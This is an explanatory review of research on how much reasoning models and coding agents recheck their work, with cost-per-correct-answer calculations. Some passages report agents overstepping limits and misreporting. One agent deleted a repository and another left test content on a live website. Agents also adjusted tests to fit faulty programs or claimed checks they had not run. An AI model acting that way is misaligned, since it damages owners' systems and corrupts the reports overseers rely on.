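Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, show a trace in which OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b looks for the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 997 and divided by 1,000. It finds 333 and confirms the answer by multiplying 997 by 333 to get 332,001. Then it writes that it is done, solves the problem again by a different method, and gets 333 again. In 2024, Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues raised the question of whether models do too much of this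 in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a paper on "overthinking".

### What the rechecks find

The most detailed count is by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They collected traces from four fairly small models working on four sets of mathematics questions: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The AIME24 and AIME25 questions come from a hard American school competition, and those in AMC23 and MATH500 are easier.

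The researchers split each trace into steps at the line breaks and had another model, GPT-5, label them. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly commented on the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 then separated rechecks from "rethinks", which change the approach, and labelled each recheck as corrective or confirmatory.

Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of a reasoning trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40 to 58 percent of the reflective steps were rechecks. About 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

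To test the labels, a human expert classified 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7 percent of them. The expert found 482 rechecks, 54 of them (11 percent) corrective. The labels seem reliable, but GPT-5's instructions counted a recheck as "confirmatory" if it confirmed a correct result, overlooked a real error or introduced a new one. Some of the 85 to 95 percent may therefore be bad checks of wrong results, which is a reason to improve the checks, but not necessarily to do fewer of them.

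These figures alone don't support Long and colleagues' conclusion that models overuse self-verification. The patch test found an error in only 8 runs out of 100 and was still worth seven times the resources it used. The rechecks in the expert's sample found errors slightly more often than the patch test did.

They also point out that reflective steps are most frequent on MATH500, where errors are rarer. This looks like a better sign of misplaced effort, since a check is worth less when an error is less likely. But the comparison depends on whether you count checks or tokens. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models restate their answers more often on easier problems, but all eight models they studied wrote more tokens after their first answer on the harder AIME problems than on MATH500. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote about 3,700 on each AIME set and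 2,300 on MATH500.

### Suppressing the rechecks

Long and colleagues also tried stopping the rechecks. In the simplest version, a small classifier scanned the trace for sentences that began a recheck. After each one, the program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should go on to the next step. A plain "No need to check" worked less well, because the model often started checking again.

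The selective version suppresses a recheck only if similar ones have rarely helped. The researchers used GPT-5 to label about 10,000 rechecks from traces on older competition problems, and about 70 percent were labelled unnecessary. When the reasoning model begins a new recheck, the program finds the 30 labelled cases whose surrounding text is most similar. It suppresses the recheck if more than 80 percent of those cases were labelled unnecessary, and it does not intervene in rethinks.

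They tested both versions on three of the models, adding a fifth problem set, Olympiad Bench. Without any suppression, Qwen3-8B answered 80.95 percent of the questions correctly and used 11,361 tokens per question on average. The changes from each model's normal results were:

| Model | Tokens saved by suppressing all rechecks | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved by selective suppression | Change in accuracy (points) |
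|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,290 | −1.39 | 975 | +0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,305 | −1.70 | 914 | +0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 919 | −2.45 | 650 | −0.88 |

Selective suppression shortened the traces by 8 or 9 percent, and accuracy hardly changed in two of the three models. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in length of up to 20.3 percent, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500, which also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The largest reduction in length from the selective method was 16.8 percent.

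### The break-even price of a right answer

Whether these rechecks are worth their tokens depends on what a right answer is worth to the task owner. A recheck pays for itself if

chance that it turns a wrong final answer into a right one × value of a right answer > tokens it uses × price of a token

The chance on the left is net of cases where rechecking makes a right answer wrong. It differs from the share of corrective rechecks because a recheck can correct an intermediate result without affecting the final answer, for example if the model would have corrected the slip a few lines later anyway.

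The suppression experiment measures the combined token use and accuracy gain of all the rechecks in a trace. For Qwen3-8B, the rechecks used 1,290 tokens per question and raised accuracy by 1.39 percentage points. Dividing 1,290 by 0.0139 gives about 93,000 tokens for each additional right answer. The figure is about 77,000 for QwQ-32B and 38,000 for the DeepSeek model.

If a million tokens cost a dollar, 93,000 tokens would cost about nine cents. An owner who wants the answer to a competition puzzle might not pay that, but one who needs a correct figure for a bridge would pay far more. By the task owner's benchmark, the same rechecks can be excessive for one owner and worthwhile for another, even though about nine in ten confirm what the model already had.

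The calculation also suggests that most corrections make little difference to the final answer. If a typical recheck takes 200 tokens, then at 93,000 tokens per additional right answer, only about one recheck in 465 would change the outcome, although roughly one in nine corrects something.

Some rechecks improved accuracy much more per token than others. For Qwen3-8B, the rechecks that the selective method allowed but full suppression removed used 315 tokens and added 1.87 points of accuracy. That is about 17,000 tokens per additional right answer, almost the same as for the other two models and not much more than the 14,000 that Qwen3-8B uses per right answer overall. The records of earlier rechecks apparently helped separate useful rechecks from useless ones.

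### Why equal accuracy is stronger evidence

Unchanged accuracy when rechecks are suppressed is better evidence of excessive rechecking than the share of rechecks that only confirm an answer, because it shows what the answers would have been without the rechecks. The share counts a recheck as useful even if it fixes a slip that the model would have fixed anyway, and it omits the harm when a recheck makes the reasoning worse.

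Equal accuracy also means we don't need to know how much a right answer is worth. If a set of rechecks uses tokens without changing accuracy, an owner who cares only about right answers and tokens should want to remove it, whatever the stakes.

The selective method also chose which rechecks to suppress before their results were available. This matters because a check that turns out to be useless may still have been sensible, as with most tests of the patch. A program with access to 10,000 earlier cases could predict that the suppressed rechecks would have little value, but the model had no such records.

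The claim of equal accuracy is the weak point. Each average rests on 2,294 runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same 60 AIME problems, and chance alone could easily move such an average by half a point. So Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.48 points may well be luck, and selective suppression could have lowered its accuracy by half a point. In that case, the suppressed rechecks would have produced one more right answer for about every 195,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at a dollar per million. The experiment gives good reason to think that these rechecks are excessive for someone who values an answer at a few cents. It can't establish this for someone who would lose a thousand dollars from a wrong answer, because a loss of accuracy far too small for the experiment to detect would justify the rechecks.

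### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues studied what a model writes after it first produces a complete answer, using eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each place in a trace where an answer appeared, and human reviewers accepted about 94 percent of the 426 marks they examined.

More than 90 percent of these later passages left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually less than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model.

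The number of tokens a right answer must be worth for rechecking to break even varies widely between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 894 tokens after its first answer and gained 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, or about 31,000 tokens for each additional right answer. Magistral-Small-2506 wrote 6,477 tokens and gained 3 points, or about 216,000 tokens for each. Magistral had fewer errors to find, because its first answer was wrong 18 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for the DeepSeek model, so it was not necessarily worse at checking.

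The researchers then had Qwen3-8B stop as soon as it produced an answer. It used 30 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Accuracy fell most on AIME25, by 5.8 points, compared with 3 points on MATH500. When a second classifier let the model go on to a third answer on problems that seemed likely to need it, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points and the model used 24.5 percent fewer tokens.

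Rechecking gains more right answers per question on hard problems, but the model also uses more tokens on it there. Stopping early saved 5,334 tokens per problem on the harder AIME25 set and 2,843 on MATH500. For each right answer lost, it saved about 92,000 tokens on AIME25 and about 95,000 on MATH500. If a right answer is worth the same on both sets, an owner who would accept the extra tokens on one should accept them on the other.

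These losses are larger than those from suppressing rechecks. Long and colleagues suggest that stopping at the first answer also removes rethinks, which they consider essential on hard problems.

### When the model has made up its mind

Other researchers try to detect when a model has settled on its answer, whether or not it has written the answer down. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stopping when the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also uses probes, and reports keeping 89 percent of the accuracy while saving 39 percent of the tokens, or 98 percent while saving 26 percent. (If a model gets 80 percent of questions right, keeping 98 percent of that accuracy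 means losing 1.6 points.)

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that models keep generating text after settling on an answer, even on hard questions. On three difficult test sets, about 32 to 67 percent of the tokens came after the model's answer last changed.

However, one can identify the last change only after the trace ends. Before then, an answer that will never change again may look just like one that will change in the next paragraph. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a model to predict a good place to stop and finds a clear turning point on easy problems, but no such sharp transition on AIME25 or on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper suggests that reasoning after the first answer may be needed for self-correction on those two benchmarks.

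Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this difference between hindsight and foresight matters. They tested ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight test sets, and compared them with an ideal method that looks up the right answer and picks the smallest token budget that produces it. On mathematics and science questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 82.4 percent correctly with its full trace and 89.4 percent with the ideal method, which also used fewer tokens. Two of the better practical methods scored 77.3 percent, and TERMINATOR, which the researchers had to retrain, scored 45 percent. A very cautious method kept the full trace's accuracy but saved few tokens.

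The ideal method's advantage overstates the waste, because a method that knows the answer can also benefit from lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, each possible stopping point gives the model another chance to be right. The practical methods failed mostly by stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer, so they often cut off the original work rather than a recheck. The audit shows that it is hard to know when to stop, but it provides little evidence about the value of rechecking a finished answer.

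It also found cases in which continuing did harm. When gpt-oss-20b would have answered correctly at one stopping point, it answered wrongly at later points less than 1 percent of the time on recent AIME problems, but 13 percent of the time on the hard science questions. Some of this is chance, because a model can give different answers from the same trace. To account for this, the researchers stopped traces at random places and had the model answer eight times from each. Accuracy still fell from earlier to later stopping points, by an average of 1.2 percentage points more than chance would explain.

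If a model rechecks a right answer and switches to a wrong one, some of its rechecks can have negative value even before counting the tokens they use. This is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, because the theorem assumes a reasoner that revises its beliefs correctly, and such a model doesn't.

Besides accuracy, the owner may want a trace that supports the answer well. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well each shortened trace supported its answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Even when the answer was correct, the scores were usually lower than for full traces. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores fell by about 10 points or more for every method and model scored. An owner who has to review the argument may find some of the text useful even if it didn't change the answer.

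### Where the rechecking comes from

Developers usually turn a language model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behaviour that led to rewards. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model using the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open model. The training gave separate rewards for a right answer and for putting the working in the required format, but none for length.

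Such a reward doesn't penalize rechecking until the model runs out of room to write. If rechecking has even a tiny net chance of correcting the final answer, it raises the expected reward. Training therefore doesn't discourage a recheck that uses 200 of the owner's tokens and helps once in 10,000 times. This is the zero-cost case from the paperclip argument, applied to the incentives during training. A habit formed under those incentives needn't come from any calculation by the model.

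This explains why training might leave useless rechecks in place, but the evidence that training rewards rechecks for fixing mistakes is weak. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the accuracy gained from everything it wrote afterwards grew by only 0.1 points. For the larger model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first attempt in both cases, but both models were trained on mathematics, and two models are too few to settle the question.

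Rechecking might instead be a by-product of learning from long solutions. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two small models on correct solutions written by stronger ones, cutting the solutions off at different points, from the first statement of the answer to the sixth. Each version of the training data had the same total length. Models trained on solutions with six statements of the answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on solutions with one, and nearly all of the improvement was in their first answers. The models trained on six also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem, which added only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions exposed the models to more ways of solving a problem. If so, a developer could have a good reason to train a model on rechecks even though the model gains little from rechecking its own answers.

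Some developers teach checking directly. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to propose a solution, verify it, and then stop if they judge it correct or try again if they judge it incorrect. The models first imitate a few thousand examples containing up to four attempts each, with more attempts for harder problems. They are then trained with reinforcement learning. In one version, a model gets +1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. In another, it also gets a reward each time it judges a solution accurately.

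The imitation stage, which used about 3,100 examples, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 51 to 81.6 percent. The examples also gave the model correct solutions to imitate, so the 30-point gain can't be attributed to checking alone. The same model reached 80.2 percent by imitating a similar number of traces from a larger reasoning model.

S2R doesn't penalize length either, but its pattern allows only one verification per proposed solution, so a model that follows it can't keep confirming an answer it has accepted. The quality of that one check matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues noticed that existing models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again, whereas an ideal check would look at it from a new angle. They therefore also collected examples in which a model verified the answer without re-solving the problem, since such a check is less likely to repeat the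 original mistake.

Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that carry out verification. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a game that involves combining given numbers to make a target number, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The trained model writes out one attempt after another and marks each as working or not. It has 576 attention heads, components that let it draw on earlier parts of the text. When the model reached a correct result, 33 of these heads paid particular attention to the target number in the question. Disabling as few as three of them could stop the model from verifying its attempts.

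With its verification disabled, the model no longer detected when it had found a correct solution, and its internal predictions looked much like those after a failed attempt. In this game, the model uses verification to determine when it can stop, so removing it wouldn't save tokens.

The question includes the target number, so the model only has to compare its result with that number. A model that rechecks a proof or an estimate usually has no such target, and may use a quite different mechanism. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism even for the game, and other small sets of heads also worked. They found similar components in the model before its reinforcement learning, and in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. This fits the view of Long and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes models use an existing checking ability much more often,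 rather than creating that ability.

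## Whether coding agents test their work too much or too little

A coding agent can check its work by running the program it has written, as well as by rereading its reasoning. Each test adds to the owner's bill, partly because the model has to process the output. Of three 2026 studies of checking by running code, one found agents rechecking programs that already worked, and two found agents submitting faulty programs that more or better checks would have caught.

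### Asking an agent to be certain

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested how the wording of a request changes what an agent does. Both work at the company PointFive, and their paper also proposes a program to control what agents spend. They fixed their hypotheses and measures before seeing any results, which limits how far a commercial interest could have shaped the findings.

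The experiment used 24 small programming tasks, such as correcting a function that returned the discount on a price instead of the discounted price. The agent could run one set of tests but not a second, hidden set. The researchers collected 4,644 valid runs from Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight models. The models ran in two harnesses, a small one called Pi and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The basic request gave the test command and told the agent to stop when the tests passed. One variant added that the agent must "Re-verify the change repeatedly" and not finish until it was certain beyond any doubt. The researchers compared runs with the same model, task and harness, so the added wording is the likely cause of any consistent difference. With that wording, all six open models made more tool calls after the tests had passed, typically 1.75 more. They also rechecked one more thing they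 had already settled, but didn't solve more tasks. In the most extreme run, Kimi-K2.6 passed the full test suite and then ran it six more times.

The tasks were deterministic, so those six reruns were worthless whatever the stakes. But after one set of tests passed, GLM-5.2 also checked requirements in the request that the tests didn't cover. That check might have found an error that the hidden tests would also have found.

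The comparison shows that an owner can cause excess checking by asking for certainty. It is weaker evidence that agents check too much when nobody asks them to, because these agents were following an order that contradicted the instruction to stop. In 94 percent of all runs, the agent never repeated a test that had passed. But *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that was told to run a test file once, saw all 38 tests pass, and ran it again. A single example doesn't show how common this is or why the agent did it.

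The tasks also left little room for extra checks to improve results. In the runs that Weinberger and Hozez used to study a different instruction, agents given the basic request succeeded 96.5 percent of the time. If that rate held here, perfect checking could have added only 3.5 points. They estimate that they could have detected a gain of about 2.8 points or more in that comparison, which was larger than this one. The extra checks could therefore have caught three-quarters of the errors without producing a detectable gain.

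Even if the extra checking had caught every error, it might not have been worth the cost. For Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the demand for certainty multiplied the cost per success by 2.7, though this figure comes from a handful of runs. If perfect checking cost that much, the owner would pay for 1.7 additional runs on every task to prevent failures in 3.5 tasks out of 100, or about 49 runs per failure prevented. At 20 cents a run, that is nearly ten dollars, which is worth paying for a payment system but not for a throwaway script.

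### The runs that cost 18 times as much

The paper's most striking figure doesn't come from varying the request. A language model read 2,801 reasoning traces, without knowing which request the agent had received, and rated how much redundant checking each one contained:

| Level of redundant checking | Runs | Median cost, relative to runs with none | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1 | 6 |
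| 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 8 |
| 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15 |

Success rates were about the same at every level. Runs with heavy rechecking were 18 times as expensive, but the runs also differed in model, task and harness, so rechecking may not have caused the difference.

The harness could account for much of the difference. On matched tasks, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi. Tests made up about half of Claude Code's tool calls and 22 percent of Pi's. If most of the runs with heavy rechecking came from Claude Code, the 18-fold figure would largely reflect the price of using Claude Code.

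The table gives some reason to suspect this. The runs in the last row made 2.5 times as many tool calls as those in the first but cost 18 times as much, so each call cost about seven times as much. Part of that increase comes from the longer record, which the model reprocesses at each step. But Claude Code also sends the model 12 to 15 times as much fixed text as Pi does, mainly instructions and tool descriptions. Agents may also both think longer and check more on tasks they find hard.

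Weinberger and Hozez call the 18-fold figure an association, so the controlled comparison is a better guide to how much reasoning redundant checking adds. In that comparison, the demand for certainty increased the open models' reasoning by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9.

### How rarely agents test between edits

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding models on harder work, using about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, an agent does a job by typing commands, and in SWE-bench Verified, it repairs real faults in open-source software. Without added checking, the models solved 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers picked the tasks to cover a range of difficulty, so these are not typical success rates.

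In the Terminal-Bench runs, agents seldom tested one edit before making the next. Depending on the model, they ran a recognized check after 6.2–13.6 percent of editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run. Counting checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5 percent.

This isn't necessarily careless. An agent that builds a program in ten edits and then tests the finished program would score 10 percent, and a half-built program often can't be tested at all. The count also misses any check that the researchers' software didn't recognize. To know whether the agents tested too little, we need to know what happens when they test more.

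Zhang and colleagues had the harness remind the agent to check its recent changes. One version sent the reminder as a user message after an edit, and agents ran a recognized check within two turns of 58 to 72 percent of these reminders. Across three versions, accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points, and agents produced 14 to 25 percent less output. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the versions raised accuracy by more than 3 points and cut cost by at least a tenth, while the third left accuracy almost unchanged.

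An owner should want a reminder that raises accuracy and lowers cost, however much a solved task is worth. However, each average comes from roughly 600 runs, so chance could account for a couple of points. The effect also varied widely. One reminder raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy by 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the added checks damaged the work being checked. In another design, the harness instructed agents at the start to verify their work. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max responded by deleting a repository so that it could run another test. The deletion removed a script that the finished system needed, and the agent failed a task that it had passed without the instruction. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was instructed to recheck its work under a different design, it uploaded test content to a live website, left it there, and failed the task.

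### What an additional solved task costs

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of adding checks at the end of a task. With a completion gate, the harness rejects the work when the agent tries to finish and prompts it to continue, whether or not the work is correct. With independent review, a separate, cheaper model (the critic) examines the result and can run its own checks but can't change anything. The agent then gets the critic's findings and can revise its work.

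We can compare these by what the owner pays for each additional solved task, measured in ordinary runs:

extra cost per additional solved task = (cost relative to an ordinary run − 1) ÷ increase in the share of tasks solved

If review makes a run 20 percent more expensive and solves 8 more tasks in 100, for example, each additional task costs 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 ordinary runs. The researchers tested four kinds of review and three rejecting gates:

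| Added check | Benchmark | Accuracy gain (points) | Cost relative to an ordinary run | Extra cost per additional solved task (ordinary runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Terminal-Bench | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.4 to 4.2 |
| Rejecting gate | Terminal-Bench | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 10 to 36 |
| Independent review | SWE-bench Verified | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 | 0 to 1.0 |
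| Rejecting gate | SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 | 7.7 to 14 |

The last column pairs the lowest cost with the largest gain and the highest cost with the smallest gain, so each design falls within its range. The ranges for review and rejection don't overlap on either benchmark. An ordinary Terminal-Bench run cost about 40 cents, so each additional task cost between about 55 cents and $1.70 with review, and between $4 and $14.50 with rejection.

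Without added checks, the owner pays for 1.4 runs per solved task on SWE-bench Verified, because some runs fail. Each additional task solved through review costs at most 1.0 run. So if running the agent on these tasks is worth the money, review is too. On Terminal-Bench, where a solved task normally costs 1.8 runs, the same is true at the low end of the range of review costs, but not at the high end.

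A rejecting gate leads to many extra steps, partly because it sends back correct work along with faulty work, and the agents had already solved more than half of these tasks. After a rejection that came as a user message, they typically took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model. They changed files in 86 to 96 percent of these runs, although nobody had told them what was wrong.

A critic can point to a specific fault. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in a log, tested it, and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax then corrected the pattern and passed. A different model with a fresh start is also less likely to miss the same faults as the agent, but the experiment doesn't separate this advantage from the benefit of a specific fault report.

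Review also did better on work that automatic tests can't easily grade. The researchers had agents make games, three-dimensional scenes and other visual programs, then asked people to compare the results without knowing how the agents had made them. Measured by wins minus losses, review was 13 to 24 points ahead of no added checking, while telling the agent at the start to verify its work was 3 points behind it.

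Further reviews bring smaller gains, as optimal stopping would lead us to expect. On Terminal-Bench, successive rounds of review gave these results:

| Rounds of review | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per run | Extra cost per additional solved task, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | $0.47 | |
| 2 | 65.6 | $0.61 | $4.80 |
| 4 | 66.1 | $0.77 | $32 |

An owner who values a solved task at $10 should pay for the second round but not for the third and fourth. The $32 figure is rough because it depends on a difference of half a point. Four critics that reported before a single revision did almost as well as four rounds, solving 65.8 percent of the tasks at $0.62 per run. This saved money because the main agent, which accounts for most of the cost, resumed work only once.

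### Checks that could not catch the error

Adding checks helps only if they can detect the errors present. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* for finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A finite element program can run smoothly and still produce plausible numbers that are wrong.

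They gave 17 of these tasks to six models in two harnesses. The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them failed the researchers' own tests. Three language models then classified the weaknesses in how the agents had checked each failed program, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which they disagreed. In none of the 249 had the agent skipped checking altogether. The weaknesses were as follows, and a program could have several:

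| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of failed programs (%) |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1 |
| The checks were too general to establish that the numbers were right | 70.3 |
| The tests shared an error with the program | 28.5 |
| The agent adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0 |
| The agent submitted changes that it had not tested | 6.0 |
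| The tests allowed errors too large to be acceptable | 4.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was trying to predict, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and based its tests' expected results on the same misinterpretation. These checks had zero sensitivity to the error that mattered, so repeating them would not have helped.

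Hamdi and colleagues classified only the failures, so their percentages show how agents came to submit wrong programs but not how often weak tests lead to wrong programs. Many successful agents may have run equally narrow tests on programs that happened to be right.

The harness also influenced what the agents checked. One of the two harnesses accepted a program only if the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error. An agent could satisfy this rule by testing one version and submitting another, and 14 of the 15 programs with untested changes came from this harness. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary coding work. In 22 of 510 runs in one arm and 32 of 510 in the other, agents claimed to have verified their work but had run no relevant check after their last change. Those counts depend on the judgment of a single AI reviewer that had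 seen the overall results.

Hamdi and colleagues then had a second agent do the checking. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the specification. Fable could run each program but not read it, and only Fable could approve it for submission. The pair got 92.9 percent of the programs right. Working alone, Astra got 82.4 percent right and Fable 87.1 percent, but neither could run code in those attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from running the programs rather than from dividing the work.

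One case with the roles reversed shows what a separate tester can add. Fable's first program matched a known exact solution to about eleven decimal places, but when Astra tried other loads and shapes, the program failed seven of 15 tests. Fable corrected one mistake, further tests exposed another, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the researchers' own.

Testing also appears to be a partly separate skill from programming. Fable was the best of 15 models at writing these programs in a single attempt, but on average only 49.9 percent of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1 percent of the time, yet 74.3 percent of its tests met that standard. An agent chosen for its programming may therefore not be good at checking its work.

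### The same check on easy and hard tasks

The same model can check too much on some tasks and too little on others. GLM-5.2, which took part in all three main studies, rechecked finished work on the small tasks when the request demanded certainty. On Terminal-Bench, it ran a recognized check after only 11 percent of its editing turns. In the finite element study, 29 of its 40 failed programs had tests that left out relevant cases.

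The tasks differ more clearly in how often agents made errors. The value of a check is proportional to the probability of an error, and agents failed 44.9 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks but only about 3.5 percent of the small ones. If independent review repaired the same share of errors on the small tasks and added the same percentage to the cost, each additional solved task would cost about 13 times as much, or 18 to 54 ordinary runs instead of 1.4 to 4.2. The review would be well worth its cost on the Terminal-Bench tasks, but on the small tasks it would be worthwhile only for an owner who would lose a lot from a failure.

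By a typical task owner's standard, agents can easily check too much when errors are rare, and they check too little or use the wrong checks when errors are common. Selective verification systems such as *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) are therefore designed to concentrate checking where it is likely to help.

Weinberger and Hozez found a similar pattern when they varied how much reasoning effort a model applied. Effort covers planning and programming as well as checking, so this is only indirect evidence. On eight tasks that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 could already solve at low effort, the highest setting made each success 1.5 to 2.8 times as expensive and produced no additional successes. On 25 hard tasks chosen from SWE-bench Verified, moving from low to high effort raised the number Sonnet solved from 12 to 19, at about $3.30 for each additional task. Opus went from 17 to 18, which could be chance, and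 the additional task cost about $21.

The agents adjust somewhat to difficulty. At low effort, Sonnet averaged 34 tool calls on the hard tasks and five on the easy ones. But a task can look easier than it is. One of the eight easier tasks had an ambiguous request, and a file elsewhere in the project contained the missing requirements. When the request included an instruction to work efficiently and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria passed, Sonnet passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones in three of five runs because it hadn't read the file. With the basic request, it failed none of its five runs.

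## Whether agents can be taught when to stop checking

An instruction to be certain made coding agents rerun tests that had already passed, and an instruction to stop early made Sonnet 5 miss a requirement. Both instructions changed how much the agents checked, but neither helped them choose the checks worth doing. If agents choose badly because they misjudge how likely an error is, what a check would reveal or how much is at stake, better estimates should correct their checking. Better estimates may change little if agents check out of habit or want certainty for its own sake.

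Five recent systems apply a stopping rule to an agent's checks, questions or repairs. In all of them, a program or a separately trained model decides when to stop, not the model that does the work.

### Checks that could change the decision

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether an agent needs to check a memory depends on the action it is about to take. In their example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago and is about to send a parcel there. If the parcel contains routine printed documents, confirming the address may take more effort than the risk of a mistake justifies. If it contains something valuable, the agent should confirm first. The address is equally reliable in both cases, so a rule based only on the memory's reliability would treat them the same. The same calculation applies when an agent checks finished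 work instead of an assumption.

Their condition for checking uses five numbers:

- p is the probability that the address is wrong.
- θ is the loss from sending the parcel to a wrong address.
- κ is the loss from not sending it.
- c is the cost of the check.
- r is the probability that the check gives the right answer, whether the address is right or wrong.

Without a check, sending the parcel has an expected loss of θp and keeping it has a loss of κ, so the agent does whichever loses less. The check confirms the address with probability π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r). The probability that the address is wrong then falls to p⁺ = p(1 − r)/π. If the check contradicts the address, that probability rises to p⁻ = pr/(1 − π). Since the agent can choose again after seeing the result, it should check if

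c + π × min(θp⁺, κ) + (1 − π) × min(θp⁻, κ) < min(θp, κ)

Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.9, κ is 10 and c is 1. The check confirms the address with probability 0.82, in which case the probability that the address is wrong falls to 0.012. If the check doesn't confirm the address, that probability rises to 0.5.

If a wrong address would cost 15, the agent should send the parcel even after a bad result, because sending then has an expected loss of 7.5, while keeping the parcel would cost 10. The average loss from sending is 1.5 with or without the check, so the check is worth nothing. The check is also worth nothing if a wrong address would cost 1,000, because sending has an expected loss of 12 even after a good result, so the agent should keep the parcel whatever the check shows.

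Between these extremes, the two results lead to different actions. If the agent would otherwise keep the parcel, the check gains something only when it confirms the address, and the condition reduces to c < π(κ − θp⁺). If the agent would otherwise send it, the check helps only when it contradicts the address, and the condition is c < (1 − π)(θp⁻ − κ). With the numbers above, the best policy is:

| Loss from a wrong address | Best policy |
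|---|---|
| Below 31 | Send without checking |
| 31 to 720 | Check, and send only if the address is confirmed |
| Above 720 | Keep the parcel without checking |

So higher stakes can make a check worthless, even though they made more tests of the patch worthwhile. The difference is that this agent has only one check, and that check can be wrong. If a second, independent check also confirmed the address, sending the parcel would be better than keeping it, for possible losses up to about 7,300. With a perfect check, there would be no upper limit on the loss, as long as the check cost less than 9.

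Wang and colleagues also show that scoring a check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the action already chosen, though natural, always fails. Suppose a wrong address would mean a loss of 100, so that sending the parcel has an expected loss of 10. A good result lowers this to 1.2 and a bad one raises it to 50, but the average is still 10. The check therefore scores zero, and a planner that used this score would never have a reason to check. Checking lowers the average loss to 2.8 only because the planner can keep the parcel after a bad result.

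Their system, AMV-Guard, is a gate between the model that proposes an action and the software that carries it out. It lists the assumptions behind the action, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and calculates the value of each available check. It runs the most valuable check, updates its estimates and repeats. When no check is worth its cost, it allows or refuses the action. The researchers tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change device settings, after altering some of the facts that the agents remembered:

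| Policy | Cases with a harmful action let through (%) | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Check everything | 23.7 | 1.98 | 74.6 |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0 | 1.84 | 72.3 |
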